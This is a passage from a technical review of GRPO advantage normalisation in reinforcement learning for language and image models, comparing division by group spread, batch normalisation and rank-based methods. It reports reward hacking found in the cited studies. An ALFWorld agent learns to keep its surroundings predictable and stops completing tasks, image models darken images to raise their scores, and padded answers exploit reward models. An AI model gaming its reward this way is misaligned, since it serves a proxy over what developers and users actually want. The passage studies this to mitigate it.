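$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - g \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\tau^2}{G}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \rVert^2$$

Here $g$ is the exact gradient for the prompt and $\hat g$ is the estimate. The right-hand side doesn't depend on how much the responses differ in quality, so the noise stays when the signal disappears. The signal itself can be no larger than the standard deviation of the true utilities times the square root of the same expectation. Dividing one bound by the other gives

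$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \;\le\; \sqrt{G}\;\frac{\mathrm{std}(f)}{\tau}$$

With eight responses, the limit for the second prompt is about 1.4. If the true standard deviation were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the limit would be 0.14. Wang and colleagues state the ratio using the spread of the observed rewards, which includes the noise. Their version therefore never falls below $\sqrt{G}$ and can't be used to tell when a group's spread is mostly noise. The same proof works with the true spread, which gives the stricter limit above.

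The bound assumes that the noise is drawn afresh each time, even for an identical response, as in a game with random outcomes. A reward model's error is fixed for a given response, so the bound applies only loosely, and only while the policy's responses are still varied. It still shows why the size of the update matters. Without division by the group's spread, a group with almost no signal produces a small, noisy update. GRPO's division scales that update up to the size of other groups' updates.

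### What changes when the division goes

Li and colleagues tested this with a real reward model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, using eight responses per prompt and scores from Athene-RM-8B, a Bradley–Terry-style reward model. One run used GRPO, and the other used GRPO without the division by the group's spread. GPT-4o judged answer quality on AlpacaEval and the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. They also used NoveltyBench, which counts how many meaningfully different answers a model gives to the same repeated prompt.

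| Measure | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 31.92% | 48.74% | 52.57% |
| Arena-Hard creative-writing win rate | 7.1% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers on NoveltyBench | 5.28 | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Leaving out the division produces worthwhile quality gains but restores little diversity. Training with GRPO removed 3.20 distinct answers, and leaving out the division brought back 0.20 of them, or about 6%. Something other than the division therefore causes most of the loss of diversity in this experiment.

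The division mattered far more once the reward included diversity. Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, multiplies each response's quality score by a measure of how many of the other responses differ from it in meaning. This reward produced 3.35 distinct answers with the division and 5.49 without it, slightly more than before training. A possible reason is that one original answer among seven similar ones creates a wide spread of rewards, so the division shrinks the relative rewards in the groups where originality raised the reward most.

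Li and colleagues attribute the quality gains to noise being amplified less, which is plausible, but they didn't measure the noise. The division also changes the average size of the advantages and therefore the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. A run that divides every advantage by one number for the whole batch would have separated the two explanations. Their explanation does fit their finding that the division made little difference in mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards, where there is no noise to enlarge.

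### One wrong label in a lopsided group

A right-or-wrong reward can credit a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, ask how much one such undeserved reward changes the advantages in a group of eight solutions.

Without division by the standard deviation, wrongly changing one reward from 0 to 1 has the same effect in every group of eight. It raises that response's advantage by 7/8 and lowers the other seven by 1/8 each, for a total change of 1.75. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is smallest when nearly all the responses get the same reward. If the checker accepts four responses, one of them by mistake, the total change under GRPO is 3.55. If it accepts only one, by mistake, the total is 5.29, even though all eight responses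 were wrong and there should have been no update. (The paper prints 3.32 and 5.31 for these totals, but its formula gives 3.55 for the first.)

This is awkward because a single success among many failures is also the most valuable thing a group can contain if it is real. Shen and colleagues' method, S-GRPO, multiplies GRPO's advantages by a weight that depends on an assumed rate $q$ of wrong labels. If $m$ is the share of responses that the checker accepts, the estimated true share is $t = (m-q)/(1-2q)$, and the weight is

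$$w = (1-2q)\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{m(1-m)}}$$

With $q = 0.1$, a group of eight with four successes gets a weight of 0.8, and a group with one success gets 0.42. With $q = 0.15$, the estimated true share of successes in the one-success group falls below zero, so the method sets it to zero and ignores the group, and the policy learns nothing from its first success on a hard problem.

S-GRPO did better than GRPO and Dr. GRPO in training on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 46.3% with GRPO, 47.3% with Dr. GRPO and 49.7% with S-GRPO. When Shen and colleagues flipped rewards at random, GRPO learned slowly at a flip rate of 10%. At 20%, it learned nothing useful in the first 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving.

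The failure at 20% is hard to reconcile with the flipped-label experiments of El Mansouri and colleagues, in which Dr. GRPO lost only about eight points at flip rates of 20% and 30%. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's spread, which could explain the difference. But the models, problems and length of training also differ, and Shen and colleagues don't report a Dr. GRPO run with flipped rewards, which would have shown whether the division was responsible.

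### How random noise becomes a bias

Random errors that average out under Dr. GRPO can push GRPO steadily in one direction. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports a clear case. The policy predicts the probability of an event, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the policy reports the true probability. But each outcome is random, and all the responses in a group are scored against the same one.

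Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and a group of three responses predicts 60%, 70% and 80%. If the event happens, the 80% prediction earns the most. If it doesn't, the 80% prediction loses the most, and the rewards are also much further apart, because the logarithm falls steeply near zero. Their standard deviation is 0.35, compared with 0.14 when the event happens. GRPO therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it. The average advantages over many outcomes are:

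| Prediction | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.005 | −0.43 |
| 70% | +0.017 | +0.07 |
| 80% | −0.012 | +0.37 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes training favour the overconfident prediction instead of the correct one. As the policy's predictions rise, the difference between the two standard deviations grows, and so does the bias.

Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell, with rewards from real experiments. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the events happened, was 0.29 for GRPO but 0.04 or less for RLOO, PPO and GRPO without the division. All four methods were about equally accurate on yes-or-no predictions. All four also used ratio clipping, so clipping neither caused GRPO's overconfidence nor prevented it.

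Dividing by the group's spread causes the miscalibration. RLOO and GRPO without the division still compare responses within a group, and both stay calibrated. PPO avoids the problem because it doesn't divide by the group's spread, and RLOO and undivided GRPO get the same benefit without a critic.

Overconfidence is only one of the forms that the bias can take. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. For very large groups, they show that GRPO aims approximately at

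$$\tilde p_k \propto \frac{p_k}{s_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of outcome $k$ and $s_k$ is the spread of the rewards when that outcome occurs. In the example above, 0.7 divided by 0.14 and 0.3 divided by 0.35 give a target of about 85% instead of 70%. With several outcomes, the same formula can make the predicted probabilities too extreme, make them too even, or move probability from one outcome to another. It leaves them correct only if all the spreads are equal.

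Ye and colleagues then trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search news articles and forecast events. Dividing by the group's spread made its probabilities worse under two scoring rules but hardly changed how often its top prediction was right. In these runs the error was indeed overconfidence.

This exact bias may not appear in ordinary RLHF, because a reward model that scores finished answers doesn't draw a random outcome for each group. But noise in the scores still changes the spread that GRPO divides by, so its effects may not average out.

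### When a minor reward takes over

Developers often add a small secondary reward to the main one and assume that a small coefficient will keep its influence small. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how dividing by the group's spread can make this assumption fail. Wang trained Qwen3-4B on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The model earned 10 points for completing a task and 0 for failing. At each step it also predicted what it would observe next, and it received a small reward if the prediction was more accurate than the previous one or a small penalty if it was less accurate. A coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1 limited the total effect on an attempt's reward to at most 0.1.

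When all the attempts in a group fail, the main reward is the same for all of them. Leaving aside a small penalty for invalid actions, attempt $i$ has a total reward of $C + \lambda s_i$, where $s_i$ comes from its predictions. GRPO's advantage is then

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda\,(s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda\,\mathrm{std}(s)} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\mathrm{std}(s)}$$

The coefficient cancels, and predictability alone decides which attempts training reinforces. All-fail groups are common while a model is still bad at a task.

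| Reward | Treatment of the advantages | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | Divided | 49.5% |
| Task only | Not divided | 52.6% |
| Task and prediction | Divided | 1.0% |
| Task and prediction | Not divided | 51.6% |
| Task and prediction | Divided, all-fail groups skipped | 39.6% |
| Task and random noise | Divided | 23.4% |

In the run that ended at 1.0%, the success rate rose to 34.4% and then fell to zero. By the end, the model used all 50 of its steps and never completed a task, but it predicted every observation correctly because it had learned to keep its surroundings predictable. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference, as the formula implies. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters also collapsed. In another collapsed run, Wang turned the division off after 70 steps of complete failure, and the model didn't recover.

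The row with random noise helps separate the two kinds of error. Wang replaced the prediction reward with random values that had the same variance at each step but that the model couldn't influence. Amplified noise lowered the model's score by about 26 points but never left it stuck at zero, whereas a reward the model could influence destroyed its performance. Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 1.0% and 51.6% is far too large to be an accident.

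The prediction reward was accurate, but the same algebra applies to reward-model errors. Suppose several answers are equally good and the reward model scores the longer ones slightly higher. Dividing by the group's spread cancels the size of this bias, so on such prompts a slight length bias pushes the policy as hard as a severe one.

### The case for dividing

Many developers divide by the group's spread, and Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that doing so gives each prompt a suitable step size. A gradient is only reliable near the current weights, so the safe step size depends on the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. For a right-or-wrong reward and a simplified policy, they prove that the curvature on a prompt is at most a constant times the variance of the reward, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's chance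 of a right answer.

A prompt with a small spread has low curvature, so the update can take a longer step on it. GRPO divides the update by the spread, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which doubles it when $p = 0.5$ and multiplies it by 4.6 when $p = 0.05$. Dividing by the spread improves the guaranteed rate of convergence if the gradients of different prompts don't interfere with each other and the spread is small enough on average over the prompts and the course of training. In a real training run, Ge and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.41 between curvature and variance. The gradients of different prompts interfered very little at first but more as training went on.

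One study compared dividing by the group's spread, dividing by a single number shared across the batch, and not dividing at all. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school mathematics, all three did about equally well for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, dividing by the group's spread was ahead of no division by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 points on harder ones, measured on the training problems. The gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the three methods ended in a statistical tie. On a harder training set, the methods ranked in the same order as with the small model, but that result comes from a single run.

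*RAGEN-2* also reports a result that favours the division, though Wang and colleagues don't present it that way. On FrozenLake, a navigation game that gives a reward only for reaching the goal, GRPO peaked at a 70.9% success rate and Dr. GRPO at 23.2%. On three other tasks the two were within a point of each other. Dr. GRPO also treats response length differently from GRPO, so the division may not account for the whole gap.

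All of this evidence concerns rewards that are exact or nearly so. When a checker is reliable and nearly all the responses fail, the one success is real and deserves a large update. A reward model's scores don't have this link between spread and curvature. A small spread may mean that the responses are equally good and the differences between their scores are random. Ge and colleagues leave RLHF to future work, so their argument doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' experiment, and it also explains why the best choice may differ between mathematics and chat.

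The division has a second advantage, which does apply to reward models: it limits the damage from a single extreme score. In a group of $K$ responses, no normalised advantage can be larger in size than

$$\frac{K-1}{\sqrt{K}}$$

which is 1.5 for four responses and about 2.47 for eight. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, show that as one reward goes to minus infinity, its advantage approaches this limit, while all the others approach $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the opposite sign.

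The four summaries from earlier, which scored 4.6, 2.2, 1.4 and −0.2, show both effects. If the reward model malfunctions and gives A a score of 46, A's advantage jumps from 2.60 to 33.65 under Dr. GRPO, but rises only from 1.30 to 1.50 under GRPO. However, GRPO now gives B, C and D advantages of −0.45, −0.49 and −0.56, so the update discourages B, the second-best summary, almost as much as D, the worst. Dividing by the spread keeps this group from overwhelming the rest of the batch, but the group loses most of its information.

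The cap keeps advantages bounded even when all the rewards in a group are similar. A common objection, raised by Hu and colleagues, is that the advantages "explode" in this case because the standard deviation approaches zero. Dividing by the standard deviation does multiply the deviations by a factor that grows without limit, but the deviations shrink just as fast. GRPO's problem with near-ties is that they produce advantages as large as those from groups with widely spread rewards.

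### Alternatives to dividing by the group's spread

Leaving out the division is the simplest remedy. It restored calibration in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, prevented the collapse in ALFWorld and improved the quality of chat answers. However, it also removes the larger step on hard problems with reliable rewards and the cap on extreme scores. Over-optimisation can still occur, as it did in Ono and colleagues' run with Dr. GRPO.

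Hu and colleagues' REINFORCE++ divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. The version for several responses per prompt first subtracts the group's mean. If a batch consisted of just the two groups at the start of this section, the extreme advantages would be ±0.019 for the nearly tied group and ±1.87 for the other, so the hundredfold difference would remain. Because every advantage in the batch has the same divisor, the method gives near-ties no extra weight. It still keeps the typical size of the updates steady if the reward model's scores drift or spread out during training. However, it protects much less against extreme scores, since the cap on one advantage is about 32 in a batch of 1,024 responses.

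Hu and colleagues' RLHF experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the batch-wide division. They compared REINFORCE++ with one response per prompt against GRPO with four. REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark and GRPO scored 46.8, while GRPO moved further from the reference model and wrote slightly longer answers. But with one response per prompt there is no group mean to subtract, so the runs differ in baseline and group size as well as divisor. RLOO, which compares four responses without dividing by their spread, scored 44.6, so these results don't show that GRPO's division lowers quality.

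The mathematics results are a fairer test because both methods used groups. When Hu and colleagues trained on only 30 competition problems, the model trained with GRPO solved 95.0% of them but none from the following year's competition on a first attempt. The model trained with REINFORCE++ solved 71.0% and 2.5%, and with 16 attempts it solved 40.0% of the new problems, compared with 0.4% for GRPO. When a model used Python to solve problems, subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch's spread gave an average accuracy of 24.10%, compared with 22.58% for GRPO and 21.85% for PPO, though that version also used a different form of the KL penalty. Hu and colleagues cite a much larger comparison, ScaleRL, in which dividing by the batch's spread worked slightly better than dividing by the group's. Ge and colleagues found the opposite with their 1.5-billion-parameter model. Most of the differences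 are small, so the best choice probably depends on the task.

One can also keep the division and skip groups whose rewards are too close together. Wang and colleagues rank the prompts in each batch by the variance of their rewards and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for, say, 90% of the total variance. This raised GRPO's peak success rate from 12.1% to 21.1% on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, but lowered it from 70.9% to 67.9% on FrozenLake. For Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the group's spread, the changes on four tasks ranged from −0.4 to +1.4 points. Removing amplified noise could explain the contrast between the two methods, but not why PPO, which doesn't divide by the spread either, gained even more, at 6.9 points on average. Wang and colleagues propose that when the rewards hardly differ, the KL penalty and a similar term for entropy dominate the update and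 make the model's reasoning less specific to the prompt.

Skipping groups throws away data. In the ALFWorld experiment, it removed 23% to 77% of the samples at each step, and the model finished about 12 points below the run that left out the division. Skipping groups also shifts training towards the prompts with the most varied rewards, which may not be the ones developers care about most.

A wide spread doesn't always mean that the rewards are informative. Wang and colleagues made the moves in FrozenLake increasingly random and found that filtering helped up to 50% randomness but no longer helped at 80%, because luck then caused much of the variation in reward. A reward model's systematic errors can cause the same problem. If four answers are equally good but the reward model overrates one by 3 points because it is padded, the scores might be 2, 2, 2 and 5. Their standard deviation is 1.5,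 so the filter would probably keep this group, and the padded answer would get the largest advantage that GRPO allows in a group of four.

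## What changes when only the ranking of responses is used

If training uses only the order of the scores in a group, a score that is far too high does no more damage than one just high enough to rank first. The drawback is that a lead of 0.001 then counts as much as a lead of 10.

GOPO (Group Ordinal Policy Optimization), by Choi and colleagues, changes only how GRPO computes advantages. It sorts each group of responses by score and spaces their advantages evenly from +2 for the best to −2 for the worst.

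Here are two groups of four responses, listed from best to worst score:

| Group | Scores | GRPO advantages | Rank advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 46, 2.2, 1.4, −0.2 | +1.50, −0.45, −0.49, −0.56 | +2, +0.67, −0.67, −2 |
| Near-ties | 5.00, 2.01, 2.00, 1.99 | +1.50, −0.49, −0.50, −0.51 | +2, +0.67, −0.67, −2 |

The outlier group contains the four news summaries from earlier, with A's score inflated from 4.6 to 46. GRPO then barely distinguishes between the other three summaries. Using ranks restores the distinction, so training again pushes B up and pushes D down strongly. This is an improvement because the gap of 2.4 between B and D reflects a real difference, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that B would win 92% of comparisons with D.

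In the near-tie group, the second response leads the fourth by 0.02 and would win 50.5% of comparisons between them. GRPO gives the two almost the same advantage, while using ranks puts them 2.67 apart. GRPO enlarges near-ties only when the whole group is close together, but using ranks also enlarges them when the group has a clear winner. Choi and colleagues intend this effect and write that they amplify "small but reliable" differences in order, although the order is least reliable in a near-tie.

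How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. If random noise decides the order of the three near-tied responses, each comes second, third and fourth equally often, and its advantage averages −0.67. Individual updates are noisy but don't favour any of the three on average. If the reward model always scores the longer response 0.02 higher, that response always ranks higher, and training favours length as strongly as it would if the score gap were large.

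*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) also bases advantages on ranks within the group, partly to protect training from shifts in a reward model's scores. GRPO already removes any shift or change of scale that affects all the responses to a prompt equally. Using ranks also removes uneven distortions, such as when the reward model exaggerates the gaps between good responses but not those between bad ones.

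### GOPO against GRPO

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and chat (UltraChat), and also tested instruction following. They sampled eight responses per prompt and mostly used a Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B.

Two of the reported measures, training reward and validation reward, come from the reward model that guided training. GOPO scored higher than GRPO on both throughout training and reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. GOPO therefore raises the proxy reward faster, but a policy that over-optimises that reward would produce the same curves.

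GPT-5 compared responses from the two methods on five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the method that did better on most of them won the comparison. With the 8-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, GOPO won between 52% and 61% of comparisons at every checkpoint and sampling temperature, and 57% on average. On UltraChat, it won between 46% and 59%, and 53% on average. With the 4-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, GOPO's early lead disappeared, and it won between 46% and 54% at the last three checkpoints. GOPO won more often than it lost, but Choi and colleagues' claim that it ties or wins whenever one stops training is too strong.

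Instruction following is another outside measure, because a program can check whether a response obeys an instruction such as avoiding commas. On this measure, the best GOPO version of the smallest model scored higher than the best GRPO version and reached its score earlier in training.

GOPO's speed may come partly from larger steps. Choi and colleagues calculate the noise in the gradient, meaning its random variation once the advantages are fixed. Under their assumptions, its variance is proportional to the average squared advantage in the group. That average is 1 for GRPO, and for GOPO it is

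$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(A_i^{\text{rank}}\big)^2 = \frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

which is about 1.71 for eight responses and approaches 1.33 in very large groups. The change in KL from a small update grows roughly with the square of the gradient's length, and GOPO's KL from the reference model did rise faster than GRPO's.

The extra noise comes from GOPO's choice of ±2 as the endpoints for its advantages. With eight responses, endpoints of about ±1.53 would give the same average squared advantage as GRPO while still using only the ranking. GOPO's advantages are typically 31% larger than GRPO's, which also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Choi and colleagues compared the two methods after equal numbers of steps, when GOPO had moved further. A comparison at equal KL, or with GRPO's advantages multiplied by 1.31, would show how much of the gain comes from the ranks. However,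 GOPO limits advantages to a magnitude of 2 for any group size, whereas GRPO's limit grows with the group.

### Win rates in image generation

A rank is also a win rate. If response $i$ beats a share $w_i$ of the other responses in its group, its GOPO advantage is

$$A_i^{\text{rank}} = 4\left(w_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, use win rates to train an image-generation model, after noticing that GRPO with ordinary image scores led to reward hacking. When the reward model was UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark while their scores kept rising. With HPSv2, the colours became oversaturated and quality collapsed at around step 160.

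The Pref-GRPO paper attributes reward hacking to "illusory advantage". GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, which can turn trivial gaps between the scores of similar images into large advantages. Training then reinforces whatever feature produces those gaps, such as darkness. As evidence, the paper reports that HPSv2's scores lay closer together than UnifiedReward's and that images degraded sooner when HPSv2 was the reward model. That fits the explanation, but two reward models can differ in many other ways.

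Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with comparisons. For each prompt, the image model makes eight images, and a pairwise preference model picks the better image in every pair. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of its seven comparisons that it won. Training then normalises the win rates as GRPO normalises scores. The 28 comparisons per prompt raised reward computation time from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

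Win rates enlarge trivial gaps between images even before the division by the standard deviation. If the comparisons are consistent with one another, the best of eight images has a win rate of 1 and an advantage of 1.53, whether it is far better than the others or almost identical to them. Wang and colleagues argue that the division no longer enlarges trivial gaps because win rates spread out between 0 and 1, but this spread doesn't make the advantages of nearly tied images any smaller.

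Wang and colleagues also ran a control that kept UnifiedReward's scores but converted them into win rates by comparing the scores within each group. UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well the images match their prompts, and PickScore and Aesthetic are quality scores not used in training.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
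| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

On UniGenBench, converting the scores accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained, or 12%. The rest came from switching to a model that takes both images as input together. Such a model can rank the images differently, which no conversion of the old scores can do.

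The case for ranks is stronger on reward hacking. Wang and colleagues' example images darken much less with the converted scores than with the raw ones, although both runs used the same reward model. The benchmarks don't capture this difference, since even the run with the darkened images beat the untrained model on every measure in the table. The only evidence for less hacking is therefore the sample images. It is also unclear why converting the scores should help if near-ties still get full-sized advantages. It may help because an extremely dark image with an extreme score gets no more credit than any other image ranked first.

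Another test flipped each comparison at random with a probability of 10%. This moves every expected win rate 20% closer to one half but leaves their order unchanged. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. A pairwise model that consistently preferred dark images would be a harder test, because random errors are easier to tolerate than consistent ones.

### Ranks in language models

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, apply a similar idea to text. Their method, GPRS, replaces each score with the share of the group that scores no higher, counting the response itself:

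$$B_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \mathbf{1}(r_i \ge r_j)$$

It then subtracts the group's mean and doesn't divide by the spread. Without ties, the result is GOPO's advantage multiplied by a constant. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's responses with those of the fine-tuned model from which training started:

| Task and model | REINFORCE++ | GRPO | GPRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Llama3-8B | 51.06% | 52.50% | 59.57% |
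| TL;DR, Pythia-2.8B | 65.56% | 57.58% | 66.47% |
| Anthropic-HH (chat), Llama3-8B | 65.35% | 55.14% | 65.73% |
| Anthropic-HH (chat), Pythia-2.8B | 55.54% | 56.03% | 64.27% |

GPRS clearly beat GRPO in all four cases. In two of them, REINFORCE++ did almost as well as GPRS, even though it keeps the sizes of the scores and divides by the spread of the whole batch. So discarding the sizes may be unnecessary in some settings, as long as the scores are not divided by each group's spread.

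During training on Anthropic-HH, GRPO and REINFORCE++ raised the reward model's scores a lot, but their responses became much longer and often repetitive. GPRS also raised the scores, but without this growth in length. When Zhu and colleagues varied the size of the reward model from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, GPRS's win rate changed less than those of the other two methods.

Update size complicates this result too, but in the opposite direction from GOPO. The typical GPRS advantage is about 0.28, compared with 1 for GRPO. Unless Zhu and colleagues adjusted the KL penalty to match, the penalty was about three and a half times as strong relative to the reward as in GRPO, which could by itself have kept the responses shorter. Still, step size can't easily explain both sets of results, because outside judges usually preferred both methods to GRPO even though GOPO's advantages are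 larger than GRPO's and GPRS's are smaller.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that each update gives the policy a win rate of at least one half against its previous version, assuming infinitely large groups and no penalty for diverging from the reference model. The reward model determines which response wins, so the win rate could stay at or above one half at every step while people liked the policy's responses less and less.

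With right-or-wrong rewards, most responses tie, and GPRS counts a tie in a response's favour. The gap between the scores of a right and a wrong answer then equals the share of right answers in the group, so it is 7/8 if seven of eight answers are right but only 1/8 if one is. A rare success on a hard problem is therefore reinforced only weakly. Still, GPRS averaged 47.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 47.0% for GRPO.

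Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, tried ranks as a way to correct skewed advantages. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed collection of jokes, 24 per prompt, which another language model had rated in a tournament. They weighted each joke by its GRPO-style advantage. A few very good jokes raised the group's mean so much that the median advantage was −0.479. The trained model was less funny than the fine-tuned model it started from, which they attribute to the skew. They tested a correction that spaces the advantages evenly from +1 for the best joke to −1 for the worst, so that the median is zero.

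The ratings were originally kept because the gaps between them show how strongly the judge prefers one joke to another, and ranks lose this information. The skew may not be the main problem. The method turns advantages into weights with an exponential function, so every weight is positive and a negative advantage never makes a joke less likely. With evenly spaced advantages and the method's default settings, the best joke counts 7.4 times as much as the worst, but the model still learns to imitate the worst.

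### A wrong order stays wrong

Using only ranks protects against errors in the size of a score, but not against errors in the order. The reward model overrated the padded summary D by 3 points, which wrongly put it second in its group. D's advantage is only +0.05 under Dr. GRPO but +0.67 under GOPO, because GOPO gives second place the same advantage regardless of the margin. If the reward model scored D at 5, D would rank first and get +2, while A, the best summary, would get only +0.67.

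The same limit applies to every transformation that keeps the order. Let $h$ be any function that increases with the score. If $r_i > r_j$, then

$$h(r_i) > h(r_j)$$

and subtracting the group's mean or dividing by a positive number doesn't change which is larger. So the response with the highest score gets the largest advantage under Dr. GRPO, GRPO, GOPO and GPRS alike. If it has the highest score because it exploits the reward model, all four methods reinforce it more than any other response in the group.

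Using only ranks makes sense if reward models judge the order of responses better than the size of the differences between them. This may be true on average, but it helps less as the policy changes. In Ono and colleagues' run with Dr. GRPO, the proxy's agreement with the gold model fell towards chance. Duan and colleagues' ordinary reward model misranked about two thirds of the pairs in which the worse response was longer and better formatted. On those misranked pairs, a rank-based method would make a full-sized update in the wrong direction.

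### Comparing responses on several dimensions

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) starts from this limit. If a reward model scores an exploitative response higher than an honest one, GRPO must also give the exploitative response a higher advantage, no matter how much worse it is in other respects. The paper proposes comparing responses on several dimensions separately and then combining the results.

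Their preference model describes each response with $k$ pairs of numbers, one pair per dimension. If response $i$ has the pair $(a_i, b_i)$ on some dimension, its score against response $j$ is

$$s(i,j) = b_i a_j - a_i b_j$$

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of their score. Pairwise scores can also represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which a single score per response can't. For each dimension, the method, GPRL, averages a response's scores against the rest of the group, then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The total advantage is a weighted sum over the dimensions, with all weights set to 1 in the main experiments.

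Suppose responses are scored on three dimensions and padding helps only on the first. An honest answer has advantages of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, for a total of 1.7. A padded answer has 1.8, −0.5 and −0.6, for a total of 0.7, so the honest answer is reinforced more strongly. Umer and colleagues prove the general condition that an exploiting answer gets a smaller total than an honest one if its weighted losses on the other dimensions exceed its gain on the one it exploits. Here the padded answer gains 1.6 and loses 2.6. If it lost only 0.3 on each of the other dimensions, it would have the larger total.

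The condition follows directly from the addition, and GPRL's total is still a single number for each response. The method changes the order of the responses, so a single-score reward model that ranked the honest answer first would do just as well. The practical question is whether separate dimensions produce a better order, which Umer and colleagues address with experiments.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with preference data from Skywork and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPRL also includes a controller that watches how much each dimension contributes to the variation between responses. If one dimension's share grows too much, the controller reduces that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty. After three passes through the prompts, the results were:

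| Method | Win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model | 41.92% | 1,893 |
| GPRL, one dimension | 44.21% | 1,738 |
| GPRL, three dimensions | 56.51% | 1,600 |
| GPRL, three dimensions, one shared mean and spread | 52.34% | 2,104 |
| GPRL, three dimensions, no controller | 52.84% | 1,742 |

Most of the gain came from increasing the number of dimensions from one to three. Using more than three slightly lowered the win rate. Umer and colleagues suspect that the extra dimensions contain noise and that dividing by each dimension's spread amplifies it. GPRL thus has the same weakness with near-ties as GRPO, but in each dimension separately.

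Separate dimensions alone did not prevent over-optimisation. Without the controller, the win rate peaked at 55.92% after two passes and fell to 47.82% after five. With the controller, it was 56.47% after five. Since the controller can also strengthen the KL penalty, it would have been helpful to compare it with ordinary GRPO using a rising KL penalty.

The controller's benefit after three passes is hard to explain from the published figures. It acts when its measure of imbalance exceeds 0.2, but in the run without it the measure was only 0.11 after the third pass. The imbalance may have briefly exceeded 0.2 before then. If it did not, the controller would have had nothing to correct, and the difference of 3.67 points would come from chance variation between runs.

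GPRL also depends on the preference model having a dimension on which the exploit scores poorly. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't recover a quality the preference model doesn't represent, and that dividing by each dimension's spread amplifies the model's biases. If annotators preferred padded answers and also judged them more helpful and more accurate, padding would win on all three dimensions, and GPRL would reinforce it just as GRPO does.

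## Why outputs become alike during training

A policy can lose its variety even if the reward model makes no mistakes. Comparing responses within a group, as GRPO does, can't be the only cause either, because researchers noticed the problem before DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) cites *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that reinforcement learning improves quality but reduces diversity.

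Outputs can also become less varied without reinforcement learning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity but direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduced it. DPO trains the policy directly on annotators' choices and doesn't compare groups of sampled responses. After DPO, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the answers to each question all had the same meaning. The difference between the two training stages is better evidence than these percentages, because agreement on a factual question isn't necessarily a fault. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that some model families instead lose most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning, and that some models give more varied outputs than the data they are supposed to match.

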